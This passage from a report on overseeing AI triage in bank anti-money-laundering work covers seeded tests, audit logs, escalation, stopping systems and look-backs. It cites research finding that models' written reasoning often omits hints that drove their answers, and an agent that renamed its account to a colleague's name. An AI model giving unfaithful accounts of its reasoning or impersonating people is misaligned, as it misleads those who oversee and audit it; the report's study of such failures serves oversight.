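Ghanem proposes this list but reports no experiment, and it is an open question whether organisations that do well on these indicators catch more errors. Ghanem also writes that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not reviewing, which is too strict when a reviewer would expect to see only a few errors. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no errors.

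Ghanem also suggests comparing how often reviewers miss seeded errors with how often they miss the system's own. If analysts miss 20% of the seeded errors and 40% of the system's, the seeded errors may be too easy, or the analysts may miss the same things the system does. Either way, the bank should not rely on the 80% catch rate from its tests.

### Objections to seeded cases

Reviewers may recognise the tests. Analysts at the Houston laboratory noticed handwriting that was too neat for a police officer, consecutive case numbers, and fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would hold. They recognised 11% of the completed test cases involving drugs. The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for each test they correctly identify and charges them $1 for a wrong guess, so it learns what gave the test away. A bank could do the same and leave recognised cases out of the score. If analysts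 caught 80 of 100 seeded errors but had recognised ten of the 80 as tests, the catch rate would be 70 of 90, or 78%.

Visible flaws in planted test cases may inflate detection rates less than easy cases do. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), officers rated 24% of the projected images as showing some technical flaw. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimated that removing the one type of flaw that helped officers would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. When they left out images of simple, uncluttered bags, detection fell by about ten percentage points. A bank testing its reviewers should likewise worry more about planting obvious crimes than about giving a planted case a slightly odd number.

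Even well-disguised tests may make reviewers alert only to the errors in those tests. An analyst who has seen 20 seeded cases with a missing country will look for missing countries. Buser and colleagues also warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no projected image, which is one reason airports still need tests with real objects. A bank can keep its test cases secret, replace them regularly, have outsiders design some of them, and add new errors as random sampling uncovers them.

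Reviewing 480 seeded cases at 53 minutes each would take analysts 424 hours, or 2.4% of their combined working year, and cost $19,200. Preparing the cases costs more, since Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like Houston's needs at least two full-time staff. A smaller organisation could reuse old cases whose outcomes are now certain and run fewer tests, but with fewer tests it would take longer to detect a decline in reviewers' performance.

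Staff may also resent the deception, especially if a poor score can cost them money. Some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores. Houston found that it needed the support of both managers and analysts. A bank can tell staff that it plants errors without saying which cases contain them, and use the early results to improve training and screens. Leigh Coney, the consultant quoted by American Banker, recommends sharing anonymous results with the whole team. This would also make analysts more willing to report a test they recognise.

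Reviewers who are told to expect tests may work more carefully than usual, so Pistillo and colleagues think that seeded tests probably overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. A test team also cannot plant errors it has not imagined. The catch rate for those errors stays unknown until a random sample, a complaint or an outside investigation reveals some of them.

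## Keeping records that let an error be traced

Once a sample, a complaint or a police inquiry reveals an error, the bank needs to know what caused it and which other decisions share the cause. It can find out only if it kept an audit trail when it made those decisions, which is a set of records from which someone can later reconstruct a decision and its causes. US banks are not required to document a decision not to file a report, so keeping only the required records may not be enough.

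### One record, filled in

Suppose the furniture shop's alert reached an analyst in May with a score of 40. An AI agent recommended closing the alert, and the analyst agreed. The table lists what the bank should record about such a decision, with invented entries for this example.

| Question | What to record | The furniture shop's alert |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system receive? | The data as they arrived, their source and the time | Five cash deposits of $8,000 and a $40,000 wire, destination country blank, from the nightly wire feed |
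| Which versions applied? | Versions of the feed, rules, models and instructions, and the threshold in force | Feed 7, rules 31, triage model 12, agent instructions 4, threshold 15 |
| Which earlier results did it use? | The number of each earlier decision | Customer's risk rating of "low", set in 2021 |
| What did it produce? | Rules matched, score, recommendation and summary | Two cash rules, score 40, "close: sale of stock, wire to a supplier" |
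| What did the reviewer see? | The records shown and opened, and their order | The agent's summary; customer file not opened |
| What did the reviewer change? | First judgement, final decision, edits, reason and time taken | No first judgement, closed without edits, "supplier payment", six minutes |
| What happened next? | Every action, with its time | Alert closed on 4 May, no report filed |
| Which later decisions used the result? | Found by searching later records | Training data for triage model 13; closure of a second alert in July |

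When the destination country is missing, the log has to keep that field blank. If the software filled in "domestic" and the log kept only that word, nobody could tell later that the information had been missing. The log should also record how each calculated value was produced. In Michigan, someone reading a record of $500 a week in pay could not tell whether the employer had reported that figure or the software had averaged a quarterly one. If the agency had stored the method beside each value, one search could have listed every claimant whose wages had been averaged.

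Nobody can fill in the last row when the alert closes, because the later decisions have not been made yet. Each later decision should instead list the earlier results it used, so the bank can search for the decisions that cite this alert.

### From one wrong closure to the others

In September, police ask the bank about the company that received the shop's wire. An investigator compares the alert's record with the payment system and finds the destination country only in the payment system, so it must have been lost between the two. The record lists version 7 of the feed, which went live on 3 March. The investigator sends a copy of the wire through versions 6 and 7 in a test environment, and only version 7 drops the country. It does so for every wire that staff enter at a branch.

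The bank can now use the cause of the error to search for every wire that passed through version 7 and has a country in the payment system but none in the monitoring software. Searching for closed alerts with a score near 40 would return thousands of unrelated cases, and searching for blank countries would include wires that never had one.

| Wires that lost their country | Number |
|---|---|
| In alerts that triage closed | 360 |
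| In alerts that analysts closed | 36 |
| In alerts that the bank reported | 4 |
| Never in an alert | 5,600 |
| Total | 6,000 |

A bank that searched only its alerts would find 400 of the 6,000 wires. It has to run the monitoring rules again on the other 5,600, with the country restored, to see which ones raise an alert. It also has to check the four reports, which may have gone to FinCEN without the country.

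The missing country does not explain why the agent also mentioned a sale of stock that no record in the file supports. That error has a separate cause and requires a separate search for closures that relied on unsupported claims. An investigator who stopped at the data feed would have missed those cases.

An investigator tracing an error back can easily stop too early. In 37 of the 88 failed agent runs that had human labels, Wang and colleagues traced the error to an earlier step than the one labelled as the decisive mistake. Investigators should therefore check what the first visibly wrong step relied on.

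### Links between records

The trace worked because each record pointed to the ones it came from. These links make up the data lineage that nobody at UBS was responsible for mapping. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general way to describe them in 2013, called PROV. It has three basic elements:

- An entity is a thing, such as a payment record, a score or a report.
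- An activity is something that happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as one night's run of the data feed.
- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. The word covers far more than AI agents.

In these terms, the nightly feed run (an activity) used the payment record (an entity) and generated the monitoring software's copy of it (another entity). The data team (an agent) was responsible for the run. The alert derived from the copy, and the closure derived from the alert. An investigator follows the links backwards to find a cause, then forwards to find every decision it affected.

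The bank has to choose how detailed the links should be. Links between whole files would show only that the closure, like every other decision based on that night's file, depended on the wire feed. Links between individual fields would narrow the search to decisions that used the destination country, but they take more work to build and maintain. A reasonable compromise is to track individual fields where an error would change who gets checked, such as countries, names and risk ratings.

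### Exact versions and exact approvals

Version pinning means recording the exact version of everything that could change a result. Recording only "triage model" or "latest version" is not enough, because a supplier may update a language model without changing the name the bank uses to call it. Dates are a poor substitute for version numbers, because new software often reaches branches at different times. If version 7 of the feed had replaced version 6 over two weeks, some wires from the same day would have kept their country information and others would have lost it.

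Records of approvals need the same precision. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved, which policy applied or what the software had done up to that point. In their design, called a guarded commit, when a person approves an action, the system stores the evidence that person saw, the policy version and a fingerprint of the item. A small separate program holds the only password for the action. It checks the approval against these records before acting, and does not act if anything no longer matches.

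Suppose an analyst approves the release of a held payment of $4,000, and an agent then changes the amount to $40,000. An ordinary log would show a genuine approval followed by a payment. A guarded commit would block the payment because its fingerprint would not match that of the payment the analyst approved. This works only if the agent cannot reach the payment system by another route.

The design also requires the software to write a new record whenever it applies an old approval to a new but equivalent case. The record must point back to the original human decision or authorised rule, so a bank that later finds a mistake in the original can trace every case that reused it.

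Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design's check for missing approvals on 999 artificial workflows, and it made no mistakes. They also rebuilt records from public data on code review, translation and writing, and all 252,386 stored items matched their fingerprints. This shows that the records can be reconstructed, but not that the design would stop a determined insider. They have not compared the design with a working approval system.

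### Logs that reveal tampering

An employee who closed an alert carelessly might later want to change the record. A tamper-evident log makes such a change visible. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from data. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and with a modern hashing method nobody can feasibly construct another record with the same hash.

Each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

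hash of record *n* = H(contents of record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1),

where H is the hashing method. Suppose someone changes the review time in record 500 from six minutes to 60. The hash of record 500 no longer matches its contents. If that person recalculates it, record 501 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who controls the whole log could alter a record and recalculate every later hash, leaving no mismatch. To make this detectable, the bank can send the newest hash each night to an outside party, such as its auditor. If someone then rewrote an older record, the recalculated hash would differ from the auditor's copy. An insider could still alter records written since the last transfer undetected, so the bank could send the hash more often if that risk matters.

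A hash chain doesn't restore a changed record, so the bank also needs a backup. The chain can't show whether a record was true when someone wrote it, or whether any events were left out. If an analyst invents a reason at the time of the decision, the false record still passes the chain's checks.

### What AI agents add to the log

Unlike a fixed rule, which reads known fields and gives the same answer each time, an agent chooses what to look up. The bank therefore cannot work out afterwards what the agent read unless the log lists every tool call, with the exact request and reply. The log should also keep each document as it was when the agent retrieved it. If the agent consulted a company register in May and the company changed its directors in June, a link to the register would no longer show the directors listed in May.

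Some agents keep notes from one case to the next. A note that a wire transfer's recipient is a "known supplier" could influence decisions on dozens of later alerts. Wang and colleagues observe that a stored item can be intact and still be wrong, because its correctness depends on where it came from. Each note therefore needs a link to its source, and each case needs a list of the notes the agent read. When several agents share the work, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends one entry for each handoff between them.

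Records should list separately any actions that change something outside the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some files. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of the 201 events in the log, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Someone reading the agent's final status would not have known to change the account name back.

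A list of completed actions also helps prevent duplicates. When ordinary software retries a payment, it sends the same request, so the receiving system can recognise the repeat, but an agent may write a different request the second time. The bank should give each intended action a number before the agent begins, and check whether that action has already happened before allowing a retry.

The log must also show which component produced each output. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of one team of agents and found that in 26 of 58 failed runs, a content filter at the model's supplier had stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had labelled 25 of these runs, and in 21 they blamed a different agent. Similarly, a bank's software might issue a default decision of "close" after a crash, and staff might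 later mistake it for the agent's judgement.

### Running a case again

An investigator will often want to rerun the agent to see why it made a decision. One rerun proves little, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. The agent may recommend escalating an alert when it didn't the first time, even though nothing has changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish four ways to replay a case.

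| Replay | What runs again | Useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Nothing; the software displays the stored record | Seeing what happened |
| Recorded tools | The workflow, with stored replies from outside systems | Testing a change to the agent |
| Live retrieval | The workflow and document searches, with other outside replies stored | Testing a change to the documents |
| Full live run | Everything | Seeing what would happen today |

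Only playback shows the original decision. A full live run doesn't separate changes in the agent from changes in the outside world, and it could repeat real actions unless the bank blocks them.

With recorded tools, the investigator can test a suspected cause more fairly by running the shop's case 20 times with the country blank and 20 times with it filled in. If the agent recommends closing the alert in 17 of the first 20 runs and two of the second 20, the blank field very probably affected its recommendation. If the counts are 17 and 16, the investigator should look for another cause. The test requires the same model version, so the bank should find out how long the supplier will keep it available.

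### Why the agent's explanation is not enough

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This record can leave out what determined the answer, so it isn't a reliable audit trail.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is accurate by slipping a hint into a question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another example, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but measurements of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

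In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 models that anyone can download, in 41,832 runs. Depending on the model, they acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced them. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. A bank that keeps only the agent's final summary may therefore lose the reasoning, which is more likely to mention what influenced the agent. These figures depend on how researchers count an acknowledgement, and three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

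Written reasoning may be more reliable than the lowest figures suggest. Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, though models sometimes continue writing long after they have settled on an answer. An agent that works through 300 transfers may well need its notes, but it can more easily invent a justification for a recommendation it has already made. The hint tests also used multiple-choice questions and mostly older models, so they do not show how often current agents give unfaithful reasoning in compliance work.

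The bank should keep the agent's written reasoning because it can contain useful clues. In the shop's case, the phrase "wire to a supplier" shows the investigator which claim to check. But the log of what the agent retrieved is better evidence of what information was available to it, and repeated runs with one fact changed are better evidence of which facts affected the decision. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, and testing it before treating it as an explanation.

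### What reviewers change

Reviewers often correct an agent's work, and an organisation that saves only the corrected version loses the evidence of what was wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a difference log, which records each system proposal alongside the human approval or edit. If a bank's analysts replace "supplier" with "unknown recipient" 40 times in a month, the bank can look for the fault that causes the error and add an automatic check for it.

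Their study of translations shows how such records can expose a bad rule. Wikimedia's translation tool drafts articles by machine, and people edit the drafts before publication. The researchers replayed 236,532 of these records to see what would have happened if the software had skipped some reviews. Reusing earlier decisions on identical passages skipped 16.8% of the reviews, and the result differed from the recorded human decision in 5.3% of all cases. Adding a rule to skip short, apparently low-risk passages that had passed automatic checks raised skipped reviews to 25.0% and doubled disagreements to 10.6%.

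The rule had skipped review in 8.2% of all cases and added disagreements in 5.2%, so people had decided differently in about 63% of the cases it skipped. Because each record included the reason for the skip, the researchers could attribute the added disagreements to that rule. A keyword search of the disagreements found that people had smoothed clumsy sentences and moved phrases, edits the automatic checks did not cover. But the search classified only 13.8% of the disagreements, so most remain unexplained.

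A bank could replay its own triage rules in the same way on alerts that analysts have already reviewed.

### The unfinished logging standards

In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logs, had reached the final-draft stage. A European standard that builds on it, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European catalogue lists both for publication in mid-2027. Until then, a bank can use the drafts as checklists but cannot claim to meet a finished standard.

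CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European standards bodies' circulated draft of the international standard, describes a log entry as having a time, a source, a type of event (such as a user overriding the system), the data and sometimes a level of importance. The draft would require the system's documentation to justify which events the system logs and to specify what happens when the log runs out of space. The second requirement matters because software that silently overwrites old entries could erase the evidence just as an investigation begins.

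According to the draft, developers also cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The bank should therefore update its list of fields after each investigation. For example, if someone had to guess which version of the feed had handled a wire, the bank should record the feed version from then on.

CEN's draft European *AI trustworthiness framework* links how long an organisation keeps its logs to the harm the system can do. If the harm is irreversible, the organisation must keep them until someone can identify the harm and trace it to its source. For money laundering this could take years. UBS took more than eight years to register its customer's move to Russia, and Merrill's uninvestigated alerts dropped out after 13 months. A bank may need to keep some records longer than the legal minimum.

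### What a complete log can miss

The closure of the furniture shop's alert would still be wrong even if its record had every field filled in, an unbroken hash chain and a genuine approval. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise say that their design establishes that a valid approval covered an action, but not that the approval was right. The record also leaves out any evidence the analyst got elsewhere, such as a sale mentioned in a phone call to the branch, unless the analyst wrote it down.

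A log is also useless if nobody reads it. At UBS, a monthly count of closing reasons could have prompted someone to ask why investigators kept closing alerts as "generated in error". A bank should name someone to read such counts. It should also hold tracing drills, in which someone who did not handle a case tries to reconstruct it from the log alone. One successful drill is not enough, because even if all 20 reconstructions in it succeed, up to about 14% of the bank's records could still be unusable. But even one failed reconstruction would show which field is missing while the bank can still add it.

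If a full record takes five megabytes, storing records for the invented bank's 200,000 alerts takes about one terabyte a year, which is cheap. Full records for 100 million transactions would take 500 terabytes. The bank can keep full records for alerts and much shorter ones for ordinary transactions, with just enough detail to find the transactions that share a fault.

Personal data set a tighter limit on record-keeping, because the log would contain customers' payments, family details and suspicions about them, many of which will prove unfounded. A leak could harm innocent people or alert a suspect to a report. The bank can restrict access, record who reads the log, and replace names with code numbers where an investigator doesn't need them. It can also keep personal details in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain, so it can delete them later without breaking the chain.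 A plain hash of a name offers little protection, because anyone can hash a list of common names and look for a match. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, provided the bank stores the value separately and deletes it with the details.

The hardest case to trace is one that never entered the system. The wires that UBS's partial feed left out had no score, version number or reviewer in the monitoring software, so no search of its log could have found them. Comparing record counts between systems can reveal that something is missing. CEN's draft counts an expected change that does not occur as an event, and a bank can likewise record what should arrive as well as what does. A log entry such as "1,200 wires expected by 2 a.m., 1,130 received" would show that 70 wires are missing, even though none of them has its own record.

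## Escalating a warning, stopping the system and correcting past decisions

The investigator who traced the furniture shop's missing country to version 7 of the data feed has found a fault that affects 6,000 wires. The feed will keep dropping countries until someone with the authority to change it learns of the fault and acts. An escalation route is the path that a report of a suspected error takes to reach such a person.

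### One case or the whole system

Banks have established procedures for escalating a suspicious case, but often have none for escalating a suspected fault in the system itself. For a suspicious case, an analyst passes the alert to a specialist, a committee decides whether to file a report, and the law sets a deadline. The UBS investigators who came across stray foreign currency wires closed each alert as "generated in error", which resolved the alert but did not change the monitoring.

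| | Suspicious case | Suspected system fault |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the bank report this customer? | Which other decisions contain the same error? |
| Who can settle it | Investigators and the filing committee | Someone who can change or stop the system |
| What waits for an answer | One alert | Possibly thousands of decisions |
| When it ends | The bank files a report or closes the alert | The fault is gone and the bank has corrected past decisions |

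An analyst who phones the branch, learns where the shop's $40,000 went and escalates the alert has handled that case correctly but hasn't fixed the feed, which will drop the next country too. The review screen therefore needs a separate way to report a suspected fault, whatever the analyst decides about the case. One sentence and a case number should be enough, because an analyst can't be expected to know the cause, and a form that asked for it would discourage people from reporting.

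Anyone who sees the system's inputs or results, including cashiers, data staff, contractors and customer complaint staff, should be able to report a suspected problem. The report should go to someone whose targets do not depend on the system running, with a second contact, such as internal audit, in case the first does not reply. The person who made the report should also be told the outcome, or they may not report the next problem.

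Serious faults have to reach the board. In an order against Bank of America in December 2024, the OCC required independent checks of the bank's monitoring systems, followed by written reports to the board. Each report must cover every instance in which faulty data, models, rules or thresholds let potentially suspicious activity go unreviewed, how the bank responded, and the tests that confirmed the repair. A bank could use the same format for faults its own staff find.

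### Triggers and deadlines for the invented bank

People hesitate to raise an alarm, so some warnings should start automatically. The invented bank could begin with these triggers.

| Trigger | Who must answer, and by when | What happens until then |
|---|---|---|
| An employee reports a suspected fault | Owner of that part of the system, 2 working days | The alert in question stays open |
| More than 0.5% of the expected wires fail to arrive | Head of data, 4 hours | Triage closes no alerts that involve wires |
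| Blank country fields reach twice their usual daily number | Head of data, 1 working day | Alerts with a blank country go to analysts |
| Triage's monthly closure share leaves the range of 89% to 91% | Owner of triage, 3 working days | Staff look for the types of alert that changed |
| A monthly sample of 150 closures contains three or more errors | Owner of triage, 5 working days | Analysts examine another 150 closures |
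| Analysts catch 26 or fewer of 40 seeded errors | Head of investigations, 5 working days | A second analyst reviews dismissals where a miss would do most harm |
| A lawyer, court or tribunal finds the method unlawful, even in a draft or a single case | Head of legal and an executive outside the programme, 2 working days | The bank makes no new decisions against customers by that method |

The sample and seeded-case triggers use the alarm levels worked out earlier, which give a false warning in about 4% and 2% of months, respectively. The other figures are starting points that the bank should adjust to its own history. If the second sample of 150 closures also contains three or more errors, chance is a poor explanation, and triage should stop closing the types of alert in which the errors occurred.

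A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers. At this bank, an unanswered warning goes to the chief risk officer, who has the same amount of time to respond. If the chief risk officer doesn't answer either, the affected part of the system pauses. An answer must be a decision to repair, pause or continue, and a decision to continue must include a reason and an expiry date. At Merrill Lynch, the threshold stayed in place for more than three and a half years after sampling had cast doubt on it. Under a rule like this, a named person would have had to repeatedly renew the decision to keep it.

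With such a route, the trigger for blank fields could have stopped the fault months earlier. Version 7 of the feed dropped the country from 6,000 wires in about six months, or roughly 46 each working day. If ten wires a day normally lack a country, the count would have jumped to about 56 on 3 March. If the head of data had restored version 6 the next day, fewer than 100 wires would have lost their country. The bank had no trigger and learned of the fault from a police inquiry in September.

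### Stopping the system and what runs in its place

Many banks may be unable to stop an AI model quickly. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a compliance vendor that benefits if banks feel unprepared. A kill switch shuts a model down at once. Knowing that a bank has a kill switch also reveals little about whether the switch works or what happens to the cases the model would have handled.

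At the invented bank, those cases are the main obstacle. The ten analysts can examine about 91 alerts a day, about as many as they already receive. If the bank switched triage off for a week, they would receive about 3,460 more alerts, which would take the whole team 38 working days to examine, so a manager who knows this will put off using the switch.

The bank therefore needs more limited ways to stop the system, each with a replacement ready. If a fault arrived with a new version, staff can restore the old one. If it affects one type of case, people can review those cases instead. For example, triage closed 360 alerts with a missing country in six months, or 60 a month, and analysts would need only about 53 hours a month to review them. The bank can also leave alerts open until it has repaired the fault, but suspicious money may leave the account in the meantime, so the bank needs to limit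 how many alerts wait and for how long.

Which part of a system to stop depends on which action causes the harm. Michigan's unemployment agency needed to keep paying benefits while stopping its software from accusing people of fraud. With only a single switch for the whole system, staff would have had to choose between allowing false accusations and leaving claimants unpaid, so they would have had good reason not to use it.

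Pausing should be easier than restarting. A senior analyst on duty could be allowed to pause closures of one type of alert for a day without asking anyone. Mistakenly pausing closures of alerts with a missing country would add about three reviews. Pausing all triage for a day would add about 690 reviews and cost roughly $27,700, so the head of compliance could make that decision, with a deputy on call. Before a restart, someone who did not make the repair should confirm from a test that it worked.

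An AI agent is harder to stop than a scoring model because it may have actions waiting in other systems. Staff have to cancel those actions and withdraw the agent's access to payments and records, using controls that the agent cannot reach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety platform from the chip company NVIDIA that operates from separate hardware and can quarantine an agent if it tries to leave its enclosed environment. The paper also points out that such technical controls do not establish who is legally responsible for an agent, so the bank still has to name that person.

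The bank should practise stopping the system before it has to. In a drill, staff pause one function, check that no further closures appear, process a day's cases with the replacement and then restart the function. They should time each step, in line with Ghanem's indicators for effective review, and hold a drill in the evening or on a holiday, when the usual staff are away.

### When too many warnings arrive

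An escalation route can also fail through overuse. If an agent asks a manager to approve 240 actions in an eight-hour day, the manager has at most two minutes for each, even with no breaks or other work. If one action in 100 should be refused, a manager who approves everything will still be right 99% of the time and will always clear the queue, so the manager soon starts approving requests without thinking about them.

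Automatic triggers can wear people down in the same way. Together, the sample and seeded-case triggers would give a false warning in about 6% of months, or roughly once every 17 months. If the bank ran both triggers separately on each of 50 types of alert, with the same error rates, it would get about three false warnings a month. After investigating 20 false warnings, staff would be tempted to close the next warning without reading it.

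A limit on each person's load can be calculated from the time a proper decision takes:

maximum decisions per day = minutes available ÷ minutes per decision.

If each decision takes 15 minutes and the manager has four hours a day for them, the limit is 16 requests a day. Any further request must go to someone else or wait, and the action must not go ahead by default in the meantime. U.S. Bank also capped its alerts, but it left the excess unexamined and so missed reportable cases. If requests exceed the limit for several days in a row, a bank should treat that as a possible system fault, because either the agent is sending requests too often or something in its work has changed.

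Grouping warnings by cause leaves fewer to review without hiding anything. The 46 wire transfers that lose their country information each day should produce one warning with a count of 46. People can also make some decisions in advance as fixed rules, such as a ban on releasing any held payment above $10,000 without approval. Blycha and colleagues go further and propose software that checks an agent's actions in real time against machine-readable legal instruments. They list empirical validation among the open questions. A rule written in advance also helps only with situations that its author foresaw.

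The bank should also record how many warnings lead to a change, but a trigger can be useful even if few do. An hour of an analyst's time costs about $45. If 2% of warnings reveal a fault, and each fault would cost $10,000, an hour spent checking a warning prevents an average loss of $200.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, warnings reached people with authority, but the system kept running. From 2015 to 2019, the government used software to claim back welfare payments. The software took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. As with Michigan's quarterly wages, an honest claimant who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have hidden income. The government issued debts to people who could not disprove the average, often because they no longer had their payslips.

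The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, examined who had known that this was unlawful. Blycha and colleagues cite its report as documenting automated decisions that caused harm on a large scale without adequate legal control.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging may not fit the law, which assesses income by the fortnight | The proposal goes to Cabinet in early 2015 as needing no new legislation |
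| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that an average does not prove a debt | The government does not appeal, and continues averaging |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises in a draft that the method is unlawful | The department never has the draft finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advises that the method is unlawful | In November 2019 the government stops raising debts from averages alone |

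The government stopped the system almost five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after Carney's first ruling. He ruled the same way in further cases in 2017. Each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government neither appealed nor changed its method, so everyone else's debts stood. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them.

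The same thing happened in the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt there in 2019, the government recalculated it to zero, which removed the dispute that would have let the judges examine the method. The government finally conceded in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, in November 2019. The appeals process corrected some people's cases, which may have made the scheme's safeguards appear to work.

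These events are why the invented bank's table includes its last trigger. The trigger applies to drafts because a department that dislikes a draft can choose not to ask for the final version. It applies to single cases because a ruling about one customer may rest on a method that the bank uses for thousands. It requires an answer from an executive who is outside the programme and whose budget does not depend on the money the system is expected to recover.

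Repayment took longer still. In May 2020 the government said it would refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in June 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

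### Bank of America

Whereas Robodebt wrongly accused people, Bank of America's systems mostly missed cases. On 13 October 2026 FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion, a figure that includes the $750 million penalty the OCC imposed the same day, as MLex's *Bank of America fined $1.2bn for anti-money laundering, sanctions failures* notes. A separate $11.6 million sanctions settlement with OFAC brings the total to about $1.21 billion.

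According to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026), the bank failed to properly monitor trillions of dollars in transactions and was late in reporting more than $5 billion in suspicious ones. Most of the poorly monitored money was presumably legitimate.

Software was only part of the problem. In its 2024 order, the OCC found that Bank of America had not set suitable thresholds in its monitoring system for when an alert should lead to an investigation, and had not devoted enough resources to investigations. The system could therefore raise an alert that no investigator pursued. Merrill Lynch, which used Bank of America's software, had a similar problem with a threshold. The OCC's findings do not name the software, so it is unclear whether they cover the threshold at Merrill.

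Badly calibrated alerts also caused some of the 475 apparent violations in the OFAC settlement by letting people on sanctions lists make payments and withdraw money. Other violations came from technical and human errors or from slow updates to the lists.

The main problem was that the bank was not escalating potentially suspicious activity to investigators. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports the OCC's finding that the bank knew this for years and did not correct it. FinCEN's order covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025. The bank admitted the facts in that order and that its violations were wilful, a term that in these civil cases includes reckless disregard. It had neither admitted nor denied the OCC's findings in 2024.

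Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that, according to Treasury investigators, the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other institutions to identify suspicious activity. If a bank finds suspicious customers mainly through inquiries like these, the number of inquiries is evidence of a fault in its system. Someone should have been responsible for asking why the bank's software had missed so many of the same people.

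The bank was slow to make repairs even after the 2024 order. The order gave it 90 days to submit a plan with completion dates and a person responsible for each action, and required quarterly progress reports to the board. The OCC found that the bank completed few of the significant steps and was still failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity more than a year later. The bank told CNBC that it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in its repairs. UBS similarly failed to repair monitoring faults identified in 2018, which the law firm Troutman describes as a central basis for this year's penalty against the brokerage.

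During a long repair, the bank therefore needs not only names and dates but also an interim measure that protects people from the known fault, such as sending the affected alerts to extra investigators. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* makes the related point that banks need proper oversight of monitoring technology and investigators with real power. At Bank of America, changing a threshold without hiring investigators would only have moved the backlog.

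### The terms of a look-back

When a bank finds an error in a system, repairing the system changes only future decisions. To correct past decisions, the bank has to re-examine them in a process called a look-back. Article VIII of the OCC's order against Community Federal Savings Bank, whose automated triage had wrongly closed alerts, sets out the terms of that bank's look-back.

Before the work starts, the bank must propose an independent consultant and a method, scope and timetable, and the OCC must state that it has no objection. The consultant then examines whether the bank should report activity that it never reported, and whether its earlier reports were accurate and complete.

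Within 60 days of finishing, the consultant must give the board a written report that covers:

- the number and types of customers, accounts and transactions examined;
- the cases that need further investigation;
- the new reports that the bank should file, and the old ones it should correct;
- every case in which the bank rejected the consultant's recommendation, with its reasons.

The last item makes it harder for a bank to commission an independent review and quietly ignore the result. The OCC also receives the report and can extend the look-back to other subjects or a longer period.

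An organisation that finds a fault itself can adopt these terms without waiting for a regulator to impose them. A small look-back may not justify hiring an outside consultant, but the people who ran the faulty system should not set its scope or judge the cases.

### Scope and new decisions

A review of past decisions should cover everything affected by the cause of the error. For the invented bank, that means every wire that lost its country in version 7 of the feed, from 3 March until the day staff confirmed the repair. Reviewing a shorter period is cheaper but leaves errors uncorrected. U.S. Bank's alert caps had lasted for years, but its look-back mostly covered six-month periods and so probably missed some of the unreported activity.

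A bank whose monitoring system has several faults may have to investigate the system before it can set the scope of a look-back (a review of past activity). The OCC's 2024 order required a consultant to test Bank of America's monitoring and based the look-back on the findings. The order also extended the look-back to cases in which the bank had noticed suspicious activity but had not adequately supported its decision not to report it. A bank that keeps poor records of such decisions may therefore have to investigate the cases again.

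| Wires that lost their country | Number | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| In alerts that triage closed | 360 | Analysts examine the alerts |
| In alerts that analysts closed | 36 | Different analysts decide again |
| In alerts that the bank reported | 4 | Staff check the reports and amend them if necessary |
| Never in an alert | 5,600 | The monitoring rules run again with the country restored |

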